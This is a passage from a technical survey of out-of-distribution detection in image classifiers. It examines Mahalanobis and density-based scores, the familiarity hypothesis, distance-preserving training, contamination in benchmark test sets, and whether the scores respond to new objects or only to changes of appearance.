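A distance can obscure a relevant difference even when the vectors contain it. Suppose normal vectors vary independently along 1,000 directions, and an anomaly is shifted by four standard deviations along one of them. Distance from the mean along that direction alone has an AUROC of 0.995. The full squared Mahalanobis distance adds up 1,000 terms, which total about 1,000 for a normal input and typically vary by about 45. The anomaly adds only 16 to this total on average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.60.

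Li and colleagues measured how much this matters in real classifiers by computing principal components from normal and anomalous vectors together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing whichever number gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on average across the four ImageNet classifiers. For the two vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. Most of the missing performance was therefore due to the distance rather than the vectors.

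A real monitor can't use this procedure to choose directions, because the procedure requires the anomalies the monitor is meant to detect. The choice also doesn't carry over between kinds of anomaly. In one of the vision transformers, the 32 components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist's wildlife. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which removes directions where the known classes don't differ, gave the vision transformers little or no improvement. The same was true of ViM, which combines activation vectors with the classifier's class scores.

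These comparisons did not include dividing each vector by its length, a step that lowered error for most of the networks Müller and Hein tested. Some of the loss that Li and colleagues attribute to irrelevant directions may therefore come from variation in length, which an engineer can remove without seeing any anomalies. If so, removing it would narrow the gap, but the engineer would still not know which of the remaining directions are relevant.

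### Low density and novelty

An alternative is to model the normal data directly and flag inputs to which the model assigns low density. Mahalanobis distance already does a version of this, since it corresponds to a Gaussian model of each class. Generative models, which learn to produce data like their training examples, can estimate more complicated distributions. But in 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that such models can assign higher density to images from an unrelated collection than to images like those they were trained on. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a perfect density estimate would not solve this problem, which many researchers had blamed on poor estimates.

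Their argument rests on the fact that density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. Suppose a factory cuts square tiles with sides spread evenly between 1 and 3 centimetres. Measured by side length, every size has the same density, 0.5 per centimetre. Measured by area, the density is 0.25 per square centimetre for the smallest tiles and 0.083 for the largest. The largest tiles now look three times as unusual, although the tiles have not changed. In general, if y = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates,

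p(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|,

so density falls wherever f stretches the space and rises wherever f compresses it. With several coordinates, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces f′(x).

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can put the points of a distribution in any order by density. Some changes swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, exactly as it was. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a sound method with unlimited data should give the same result however the input is encoded, but density scores can change with the encoding.

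They also construct an image in which nearly all the pixels are close to black, a few are white, and even fewer are a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density score flags only the dark grey ones, because the white pixels are packed into such a tiny range of colour values that they have the same density as the black ones.

A linear change of coordinates does not affect rankings by density, because it stretches every region by the same factor. But the layers of a neural network are nonlinear, so even a perfect density model could rank the same inputs differently at two layers. The theorem shows that density alone cannot guarantee anomaly detection, not that it usually fails. Le Lan and Dinh accept that engineers rarely choose coordinates to hide anomalies, but point out that camera settings and image processing also change the coordinates, and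 nobody designs them with anomaly detection in mind.

#### Typicality

Samples from a distribution may also almost never fall near its densest point. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 31.6 units away, the square root of 1,000. The region near the centre has so little volume that it contains almost no probability. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed testing for typicality, which means flagging inputs whose log-density is either unusually high or unusually low.

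This test correctly flags a point at the centre of the Gaussian. But Li and colleagues point out that it amounts to checking the vector's length, and other checks can miss the same point. The average of a sample's 1,000 coordinates is almost always close to zero, and at the centre it is exactly zero, so a check on that average would not flag the centre. Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh describe a change of coordinates that makes the density the same everywhere, after which every point passes the test.

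Both kinds of score also depend on how finely the model separates categories. Li and colleagues imagine normal data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed makes up 1/2,000 of the data and a typical cat breed 1/20. A model that tracks breeds will rate any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, but this difference doesn't help if the aim is to detect birds or furniture.

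In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) attribute these failures to poor density estimates. They assume that normal and new data never overlap, so a perfect model would give new data a density of zero in any coordinates, and a failure must come from the estimate. Le Lan and Dinh reply that any amount of Gaussian noise in either dataset makes the two overlap. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no method can guarantee better-than-chance detection without assumptions about what the new data will be like.

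#### When a worse model detects better

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the true density is not the best score. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and new data follow N(2,1). The monitor fits a Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1, and flags points far from μ, where the density is low.

With the correct mean, μ = 0, a new point Y scores above a normal point X when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These are independent Gaussians, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). The AUROC is therefore 0.921² + 0.079², or about 0.855. If μ is far to the left, the monitor gives higher scores to points further right. A new point then scores above a normal one whenever Y > X, and the AUROC approaches 0.921.

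The wrong model performs better because its error happens to match the anomalies. The table also includes the case where the new data lie on the other side.

| Mean of the monitor's model | AUROC, new data from N(2,1) | AUROC, new data from N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The correct model does reasonably well in both cases, but the wrong one fails badly when the new data come from the left. An accurate density model is therefore a sensible choice if you know nothing about the anomalies, though knowing something about them helps more than an accurate model does.

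Li and colleagues found the same conflict in a real network. They modelled a ResNet-50's activation vectors for ImageNet as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each class, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance. They then moved the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which turns Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. At each step, the model fitted held-out normal images worse, but its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that directions of small variance can obscure anomalies that resemble the reference data. AUROC would probably not rise in the same way for the house numbers that Kamoi and Kobayashi tested, since those differed most in the directions of small variance.

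#### Saying what counts as new

The ideal score for the one-dimensional example is the density ratio p(x | new) / p(x | normal), which measures how much more likely an input is under the new source than under the normal one. Here the ratio equals e^(2x − 2), which increases with x, so ranking inputs by x gives the best possible AUROC, 0.921. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But computing the ratio requires a guess about the distribution of the new data, such as the background distribution in relative Mahalanobis distance.

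Engineers can also make the guess by supplying examples. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. It improved the detection of most new kinds of object, though not of handwritten digits. But it lowered the network's accuracy on familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance by more than 10%.

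### Missing familiar features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that most successful detectors of new objects work by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. Their main example is the maximum logit. A logit is the raw score that a classifier computes for each class before turning the scores into probabilities, and it is a weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates. If some coordinates respond to beaks, feathers and wings, a bird activates many of them and gets a high logit. A teapot activates few, so its highest logit is low, even if the network has no way to represent a spout.

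To test this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains. They blurred the object in each test photograph and recorded which coordinates changed, to find the ones that depended on the object. Then, for each of 857 photographs of seven new kinds of object, they broke down the difference between its highest logit and the average for the predicted class.

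In the photograph with the highest novelty score, coordinates that normally respond to the known object and count in favour of its class reduced the logit by 6.23. Coordinates that respond when the object is missing and count against the class reduced it by another 1.11, and everything else by 0.18. Across all 857 photographs, the first group of coordinates accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

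This is good evidence about how the maximum logit works, but weaker evidence about activation vectors, because the weights in a logit are learned from known classes and unfamiliar features probably would not raise it. Dietterich and Guyer therefore derived three further predictions. They expected the maximum logit to detect new classes better than Mahalanobis distance, since it uses only the features relevant to each class. The table shows AUROC on five tests.

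| Known and new classes | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 new | 0.883 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 known and 10 new | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet), 6 known and 4 new | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 easier new classes | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 harder new classes | 0.732 | 0.515 |

The prediction held in every test, but familiarity may not be the only reason. New objects tended to produce shorter vectors in these networks, and Müller and Hein showed that shortening a vector can cause Mahalanobis distance to classify it as normal. A test with vectors of equal length would separate the two explanations. The supposedly new images in the two ImageNet tests also may not all have been new. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit that found that more than 40% of them overlap with ImageNet's known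 classes.

The second prediction was that hiding part of a familiar object would make it look new. With clear photographs, the maximum logit separated new objects from known ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell to 0.540. The third prediction was that learning more classes would help, because the network would have more features that an image could lack. They trained one network on 10 CIFAR-100 classes and another on those 10 plus 80 others, and used only the 10 original logits for detection. The additional classes raised the AUROC on 10 unseen classes from 0.757 to 0.886. Mahalanobis distance still reached only 0.588 with the additional training.

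The hypothesis also implies that a score can miss an unknown animal photographed with a familiar dog, because the dog activates all the expected features and the score stays low. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. They conclude that detecting novelty through familiarity appears to be an inherent result of learning features from data without the new classes.

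#### Later tests

Some later experiments fit the familiarity hypothesis but don't test it strictly. In *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a network trained on handwritten digits has more trouble rejecting characters from other alphabets than random noise. They also found that whole images shrunk to CIFAR-10's size are harder to reject than small crops, which destroy the overall shape of objects. They take both results as support for the hypothesis, but almost any theory predicts that anomalies resembling the normal data are harder to detect.

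Rabinowitz and colleagues present evidence that activation vectors contain signs of novelty, which the last layer suppresses. For a given class, many of the classifier's weights are close to zero, so the matching coordinates hardly affect that class's logit. An unknown object can produce unusual values in those coordinates without lowering that logit. In one ImageNet network, images of a particular class had an average logit of 8.96, and unknown objects that the network assigned to that class averaged 8.14, which makes the two groups hard to tell apart by logit.

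The COSTARR method joins the activation vector to a copy of it multiplied by the predicted class's weights. The score is the cosine similarity between this combined vector and the class average, multiplied by a rescaled logit. For the same class, the score averaged 0.647 for known images and 0.369 for unknown ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Their measure rewards both classifying known objects correctly and rejecting unknown ones, with NINCO's images as the unknown objects. For a ResNet-50, similarity scored 0.365 when based only on the weighted copy and 0.681 when based only on the original vector, while the full method scored 0.699. The 0.365 exaggerates the difference in novelty detection, because that version also chose the class by similarity and may have misclassified many known images. For Hiera-H, a newer network, the scores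 were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812. The suppressed coordinates therefore add something, but very little in a modern network.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, tried to measure new features directly. They used a B-cos network, a design whose entire computation for a given input reduces to a single linear map. That map shows which parts of the input the network used. If it points in a very different direction from the input, the network has left much of the input unexplained, and this is their novelty score:

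novelty = 1 − cos(angle between the input and the network's explanation of it).

Sivaprasad and Fritz add this novelty score to a familiarity score, the sum of the distances to the two nearest reference vectors. Their hardest test of new kinds of object paired each CIFAR-10 class with the most similar class in CIFAR-100. The combined score raised accuracy in distinguishing dogs from wolves from 78% to 91%, but left accuracy for trucks and pickup trucks at 83%. Across three benchmarks, adding the novelty score cut errors by about 40%, although they chose each threshold knowing the correct answers.

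Small defects are harder for whole-image scores to detect, because a scratched bottle still has all the familiar features of a bottle. On MVTec, a collection of photographs of flawed products, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.893, while PatchCore, a method that compares small patches of the image with stored patches, reached 0.991. But on the paired CIFAR classes, PatchCore reached only 0.672, compared with 0.911 for the combined score. Whether it is better to compare whole images or patches therefore depends on the kind of novelty.

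These results support a narrower version of the familiarity hypothesis. Missing features explain most of what the maximum logit detects, but the network's earlier computations can contain further evidence of novelty. Using that evidence requires a different score, and the benefit varies greatly between networks and kinds of anomaly.

### Training that preserves distances

The main technical reply to these criticisms is to change the network. Researchers call what happened to the dogs feature collapse, which means that inputs unlike the training data get activation vectors close to those of familiar inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) shows the effect in a simple two-class problem. A network without constraints gave high-confidence predictions even far from any training data, while one whose layers had to preserve distances gave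 low-confidence predictions there.

The usual constraint applies to residual layers, which add a computed change g(x) to their input x. Suppose that whenever the input moves, g(x) moves at most c times as far, with c below 1. Then for any two inputs,

(1 − c) · ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖ ≤ (1 + c) · ‖x − x′‖.

The left-hand side prevents two different inputs from being mapped to the same point. Engineers enforce the limit with spectral normalization, which rescales each weight matrix so that it cannot stretch any vector by more than a set factor.

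Liu and colleagues combined this constraint with a new output layer in SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which they introduced together with the two-sided condition described in the first section. The new layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. In 2021, Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues proposed DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty), which uses the same constraint but estimates the density of the activation vectors.

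There is good evidence that SNGP is useful. Liu and colleagues tested it on image and language tasks, where it outperformed other single-network methods and was competitive with a deep ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still ranks it among the strongest single-network methods, and it takes close to the same amount of computation as running an ordinary network once.

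It is less clear that these methods succeed because they preserve distances. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their condition is enough to explain the success. The guarantee also weakens quickly with depth, because the bounds for each layer multiply. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the distance between two inputs may shrink to about a thousandth of its original size or grow 58-fold. A network that condenses 196,608 pixel values into 2,048 activations must also give some different images identical activations, because no continuous function between spaces of those sizes can keep all images distinct.

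A deeper problem is choosing which distance to preserve. The condition in the first section requires activation vectors to reflect differences in meaning, but spectral normalization preserves distances between a layer's inputs, which for the first layer are pixels. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a suitable distance can be hard to choose for data with many dimensions. Similar backgrounds can make photographs of different objects close in pixels, and a network that preserved pixel distances perfectly would keep those photographs close together, which is the problem activation vectors were supposed to solve. Spectral normalization can prevent a dog photograph from having the same activation vector as a cat photograph, but it cannot ensure that the dog's vector is farther from the cats' vectors than they are from one another.

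Li and colleagues raise a related objection to methods such as deep ensembles and Gaussian-process layers, which are meant to measure uncertainty about a model's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even though the model can still encounter new kinds of object. When they trained a last layer of this type to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, adding training examples made it worse at detecting other objects. The argument is incomplete, because uncertainty can shrink everywhere yet remain highest for new objects, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. They also did not test a network trained to preserve distances, so their result does not settle whether SNGP has the same problem.

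### Does broad pretraining answer the critique?

If a network misses dogs because it never had to tell them from cats, one remedy is to train it on a much wider range of images. The 80 additional classes in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment helped on a small scale. Li and colleagues tested this remedy on a large scale with twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer trained on 142 million images.

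Detection improved slowly as networks got larger. When the normal images came from ImageNet and the anomalies from ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest network, which means an AUROC below 0.95. The maximum softmax probability had an FPR95 of 77.4% with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with ViT-G/14. Li and colleagues also found that, for every network, the best of six existing scores did worse than the oracle. Choosing the best directions with knowledge of the anomalies closed much of this gap.

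An oracle AUROC near 0.95 means that a large network's vectors contain most of the information needed to detect the new objects, so the dog example is weak evidence about such networks. But choosing directions is still difficult, and wider training could make it harder by adding features that are irrelevant to any particular anomaly. Sivaprasad and Fritz cite Tal Reiss and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that more expressive features can make a detector less sensitive to anomalies.

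It is also unclear what the improvement means. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was much higher for those first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, even though their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet hardly differed. ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from that larger collection, so these networks had already learned from pictures of the objects, even though the objects weren't among the final classifier's classes.

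It doesn't always matter if a network has seen the "new" classes in pretraining. A company that sorts photographs into a fixed list of products may only need to reject everything else, and a network pretrained on most of the other objects is well suited to that. It matters when the monitor has to detect something that nobody has photographed or described, such as a new type of vehicle. A benchmark can test that ability only if its new classes are absent from both pretraining and the final list, which is increasingly hard to arrange for networks trained on images from across the internet.

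## Do the scores respond to new kinds of object or to changes of appearance?

A fair test of whether scores respond to new kinds of object takes the new and familiar pictures from the same collection. But Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, noted that out-of-distribution (OOD) tests often took their anomalies from entirely different datasets. According to *COOkeD* (2025), far-OOD datasets are easier to detect partly because they differ from the reference data in appearance as well as content.

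### Faults in the test sets

Some faults in test images make monitors look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues left two image collections, LSUN-R and TIN-R, out of OpenOOD v1.5 because obvious processing artefacts made the pictures trivial to detect. A monitor could do well on them by responding to the artefacts alone.

Mislabelled images have the opposite effect. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random pictures from each of the test sets commonly paired with ImageNet and counted how many showed an object from ImageNet's thousand classes. The share was 59.5% in Places (scenes), 57.0% in Species (wildlife), 41.6% in SSB-hard (classes close to ImageNet's in meaning), 25.6% in Textures and 2.5% in a set of plants from iNaturalist. Some classes overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" and ImageNet's "hay". Other overlaps were incidental, such as a zebra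 in a picture labelled "striped". If 57% of the supposed anomalies are familiar, even a perfect detector will accept about 54% of the whole set when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar pictures.

Contamination also penalises better networks. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a new class, in front of oranges, an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a missed anomaly. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed contaminated pictures from four test sets, FPR95 fell for both the maximum softmax probability and Mahalanobis distance. It fell further for Mahalanobis distance on all four, so contamination had made that method look worse than it was.

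This audit led to the NINCO dataset, which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every picture themselves. Zhang and colleagues included NINCO in OpenOOD v1.5 and removed 1,305 overlapping pictures of places from their CIFAR tests. But they kept 980 of SSB-hard's classes in their near-OOD tests for ImageNet, so contamination probably still lowers some of those results.

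### ImageNet-OOD

Even when the labels are correct, pictures of new and familiar classes may come from different sources. Most of NINCO's classes come from iNaturalist, whose pictures may differ from ImageNet's in ways that a monitor can use to tell them apart. Yang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, which contains ImageNet-1K, so that pictures of new and familiar classes were collected in the same way.

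They first removed ImageNet-1K's own classes and every broader or narrower term for them. They also removed all organisms, because the collection's hierarchy of terms is unreliable for living things and does not record, for example, that cattle are herbivores. About 5,000 classes remained. They spent 20 hours choosing 637 that people could tell apart from the known ones, then six hours removing mislabelled pictures. This left 31,807 images, with subjects from fried eggs to capacitors. Because the dataset has no animal or plant classes, it cannot show how well a monitor detects an unknown species.

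In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K. They also used three collections of familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance: ImageNet-C (photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch. The table shows AUROC for five of the detectors, averaged over the networks.

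| Score | OpenImage-O against ordinary photographs | ImageNet-OOD against ordinary photographs | ImageNet-OOD against corrupted photographs | ImageNet-OOD against renditions | ImageNet-OOD against sketches | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 | 0.841 |
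| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 | 0.825 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 | 0.659 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 | 0.550 |

OpenImage-O also contains new objects, but its pictures come from outside the ImageNet family. All nine detectors did worse on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O. ViM's lead of 0.043 over the maximum softmax probability on OpenImage-O disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, and Mahalanobis distance fell further behind. Yang and colleagues examined the pictures on which ViM and the maximum softmax probability disagreed most. They found that ViM tends to flag images that look like textures, which appear to be more common in OpenImage-O.

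The next three columns compare new objects with familiar ones whose appearance has been altered. A monitor that responded only to new kinds of object would score close to 1. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.307 against sketches, so it gave a sketch of a known object a higher novelty score than a photograph of a new one 69% of the time. Nearest-neighbour distance did so 74% of the time. Maximum softmax probability also scored below 0.5, but not by as much.

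Flagging a sketch may be reasonable if the classifier is likely to mislabel it, so Yang and colleagues looked separately at altered pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly. With each detector's threshold set to reject 75% of the new objects, Mahalanobis distance rejected 59.0% of correctly labelled ordinary photographs and 91.7% of correctly labelled corrupted ones. Maximum softmax probability rejected 18.0% of the ordinary photographs and 53.6% of the corrupted ones. Suppose a monitor receives 900 ordinary photographs and 90 corrupted ones, all of which the classifier labels correctly, along with 10 new objects. It would catch seven or eight of the new objects with either detector, but would raise about 210 false alarms with maximum softmax probability and 614 with Mahalanobis distance.

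The last column uses ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, but the goal is now to detect misclassified ordinary photographs as well as new objects. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.659 and the maximum softmax probability scored 0.869, the best of the nine. The maximum logit was slightly better than the maximum softmax probability at finding new objects but worse at this task. Its advantage came from rating misclassified ordinary photographs as more familiar, which helps if every known object counts as normal but is a fault in a monitor meant to catch mistakes.

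### Matched distances and untrained networks

Altered pictures may simply differ more from the reference data than new objects do. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each picture in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD to the closest ImageNet-1K picture, using a separate network trained without labels on a different image collection. They then divided each dataset into 100 groups of pictures at similar distances and used a ResNet-50 classifier to compute each group's AUROC against ordinary photographs.

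Groups farther from ImageNet-1K were easier to detect, as expected. But at similar distances, renditions were easier to detect than new objects with three of the scores: ViM, Energy (which combines all the classifier's logits) and ReAct (which limits unusually large activations before combining the logits). When Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset, the intercept for Energy was about 0.86 for renditions and 0.77 for new objects. For the maximum softmax probability, the confidence intervals of the two intercepts overlapped.

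This is evidence that distance from the training pictures doesn't explain the whole effect, but it doesn't cover Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance. The matching also depends on the second network, whose distances may give too little weight to style or content.

Yang and colleagues also show that a small change to one photograph can affect the scores. When they zoomed in on an ostrich, the classifier still labelled it correctly, and its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, the ostrich scored as more familiar than 99% of the new objects on Energy, ViM and ReAct alike. Afterwards the figure was 83.7% for Energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct. This is only one image, so it doesn't show how common such drops are.

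The last check used five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Yang and colleagues reasoned that no input is familiar to such a network, so a sound detector should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset. But the detectors rated blurred photographs as more novel than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions as less novel. The AUROC stayed near 0.5 only on ImageNet-OOD. Results were similar for two other convolutional designs, except for ViM on one of them.

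The reasoning is weaker for distance scores, because a monitor with stored reference vectors can compare new inputs with familiar ones even if the network is untrained, and blurred photographs do differ from the stored ones. The contrast between datasets is more informative. Blur changes an untrained network's activation vectors, whereas new objects had no detectable effect until the network learned to represent objects.

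### Newer and larger networks

The weakness of Mahalanobis distance is partly specific to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K, the only kind Yang and colleagues tested. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested transformers and networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The table gives AUROC for three of these networks.

| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
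|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K only | 0.815 | 0.758 | 0.763 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-1K only | 0.814 | 0.865 | 0.797 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 0.872 | 0.950 | 0.859 |

Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability in all nine networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and in all but three convolutional networks of the twelve trained on ImageNet-1K alone. But even the pretrained transformer with Mahalanobis distance accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble its bagels. The fur seals were visibly different from sea lions, since a transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21K correctly labelled 92% of the fur seals.

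Some of the high AUROCs may arise because NINCO's images come from different sources than ImageNet's. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) removed this possibility by taking its new objects from ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these using reverse image searches and model-generated descriptions, and a third helped them settle disagreements. They found 655 images showing an identifiable object outside ImageNet's thousand classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray.

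Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The best combination was DINOv3-7B, a large self-supervised network, with a relative version of Mahalanobis++, which divides each vector by its length before scoring it. Its FPR95 was 64.4%, so it accepted almost two thirds of the new objects. The best detector for a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. Versions of Mahalanobis++ came first for six of the eight classifiers, though often by a small margin, so their lead over classifier-output scores doesn't depend entirely on differences between sources.

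The shared source alone doesn't explain the poor results, because the images are also unusually hard. People had mistaken each object for one of the thousand classes, and more than half of the objects belong to a close relative of the class they were originally labelled as, such as another breed. ImageNet's training pictures probably contain similar mistakes. If so, the classifiers had learned to treat some of these objects as familiar.

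Other recent tests change the appearance of familiar objects. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) splits ImageNet's classes into 500 normal and 500 new ones, placing close relatives such as the dalmatian and the Great Pyrenees in opposite halves. It tests nine detectors based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adding corrupted pictures, renditions and newly collected photographs to both halves lowered every detector's AUROC, by between 0.037 and 0.073. The best detector's score fell from 0.810 to 0.751. Both halves contained altered pictures, so the drop shows that new objects became harder to separate from normal ones, but it doesn't establish that the detectors mistook altered familiar objects for new ones. On satellite images of unfamiliar types of building and land use, all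 nine detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.57.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports larger drops for small transformers. Under severe corruption, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, averaged over five anomalous datasets, fell from 0.798 to 0.570 for ViT-Tiny and from 0.843 to 0.634 for Swin-T. Large-scale training seems to help. Zhang and colleagues compared networks of equal size and found that a classifier built on DINOv2's features beat an ordinary supervised one in every OOD test, whether or not the normal set included altered images.

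*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports that the covariance of activation vectors changes less in large pretrained models when the data change. That could make distances more reliable for altered pictures of familiar objects, but it might also make new objects harder to detect.

Appearance still affects the results when the task is to find unexpected objects on the road. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), monitors fitted to the features of one CLIP network had an FPR95 of 23–24% on a dataset of real obstacles and 53–54% on one with synthetic objects.

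These newer results don't show whether distances in a large self-supervised network would still give a sketch of a known object a higher novelty score than a photograph of a new object. Noda and colleagues' detectors compare images with text, and the figures for small transformers come from classifier outputs.

### Should a monitor flag a change of appearance?

Zhang and colleagues count an alarm for a blurred dog as a mistake, partly for a practical reason. Systems usually withhold an answer when a monitor raises an alarm, so flagging altered pictures wastes the classifier's ability to cope with them. When Zhang and colleagues counted altered pictures of known objects as normal, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10. With a ResNet-50, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608. *COOkeD* adopts the same definition because a classifier should be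 able to handle such pictures. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) holds that an ideal detector tolerates reasonable variation and mild noise.

Other papers consider these alarms useful. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should catch changes of appearance because these can make a network's output unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts detecting both new objects and altered familiar ones as a success. The concern about reliability is justified, since Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 labelled 76% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 54% of the ordinary and altered pictures combined.

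Nearest-neighbour distance responds strongly to sketches, which is a serious fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition and a strength under the other definition. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, distances were poor at identifying the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. With corrupted photographs and new objects together, Mahalanobis distance separated correctly labelled pictures from the rest with an AUROC of only 0.571, while the maximum softmax probability reached 0.808.

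*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes a third position, that monitors should identify the kind of shift, because risks and remedies differ even among changes of appearance. For a camera that checks products on a conveyor belt, a smeared lens and an unknown product could both raise the distance from 4 to 9. Someone who sees only the distance cannot tell whether to clean the lens or add a label for the new product.

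## Do the distances agree with what people judge similar or novel?

The tests in the previous section sort pictures into familiar and new. People also see degrees of resemblance, and most would say that a wolf looks more like a dog than a lizard does. If activation distances closely matched these judgments, engineers would have a reason to trust a large distance even for inputs that no benchmark covers. Researchers have checked for such a match by giving people and networks the same similarity tests.

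### Choosing the closer of two pictures

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a participant sees a reference picture and two others, and picks the one that looks more like the reference. To test a network, researchers compute its distance from the reference to each of the other two pictures and count the closer one as its choice. Random guessing would agree with people 50% of the time.

For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected 484,000 such choices about small image patches. Each alternative was either a copy of the reference with blur, noise or another distortion, or the output of a program that sharpens or colours images. Their measure, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), scales the activation vector at each position in a patch to length 1. It then takes the squared distance between the two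 patches' vectors at each position, averages these distances within each layer, and adds the averages from several layers.

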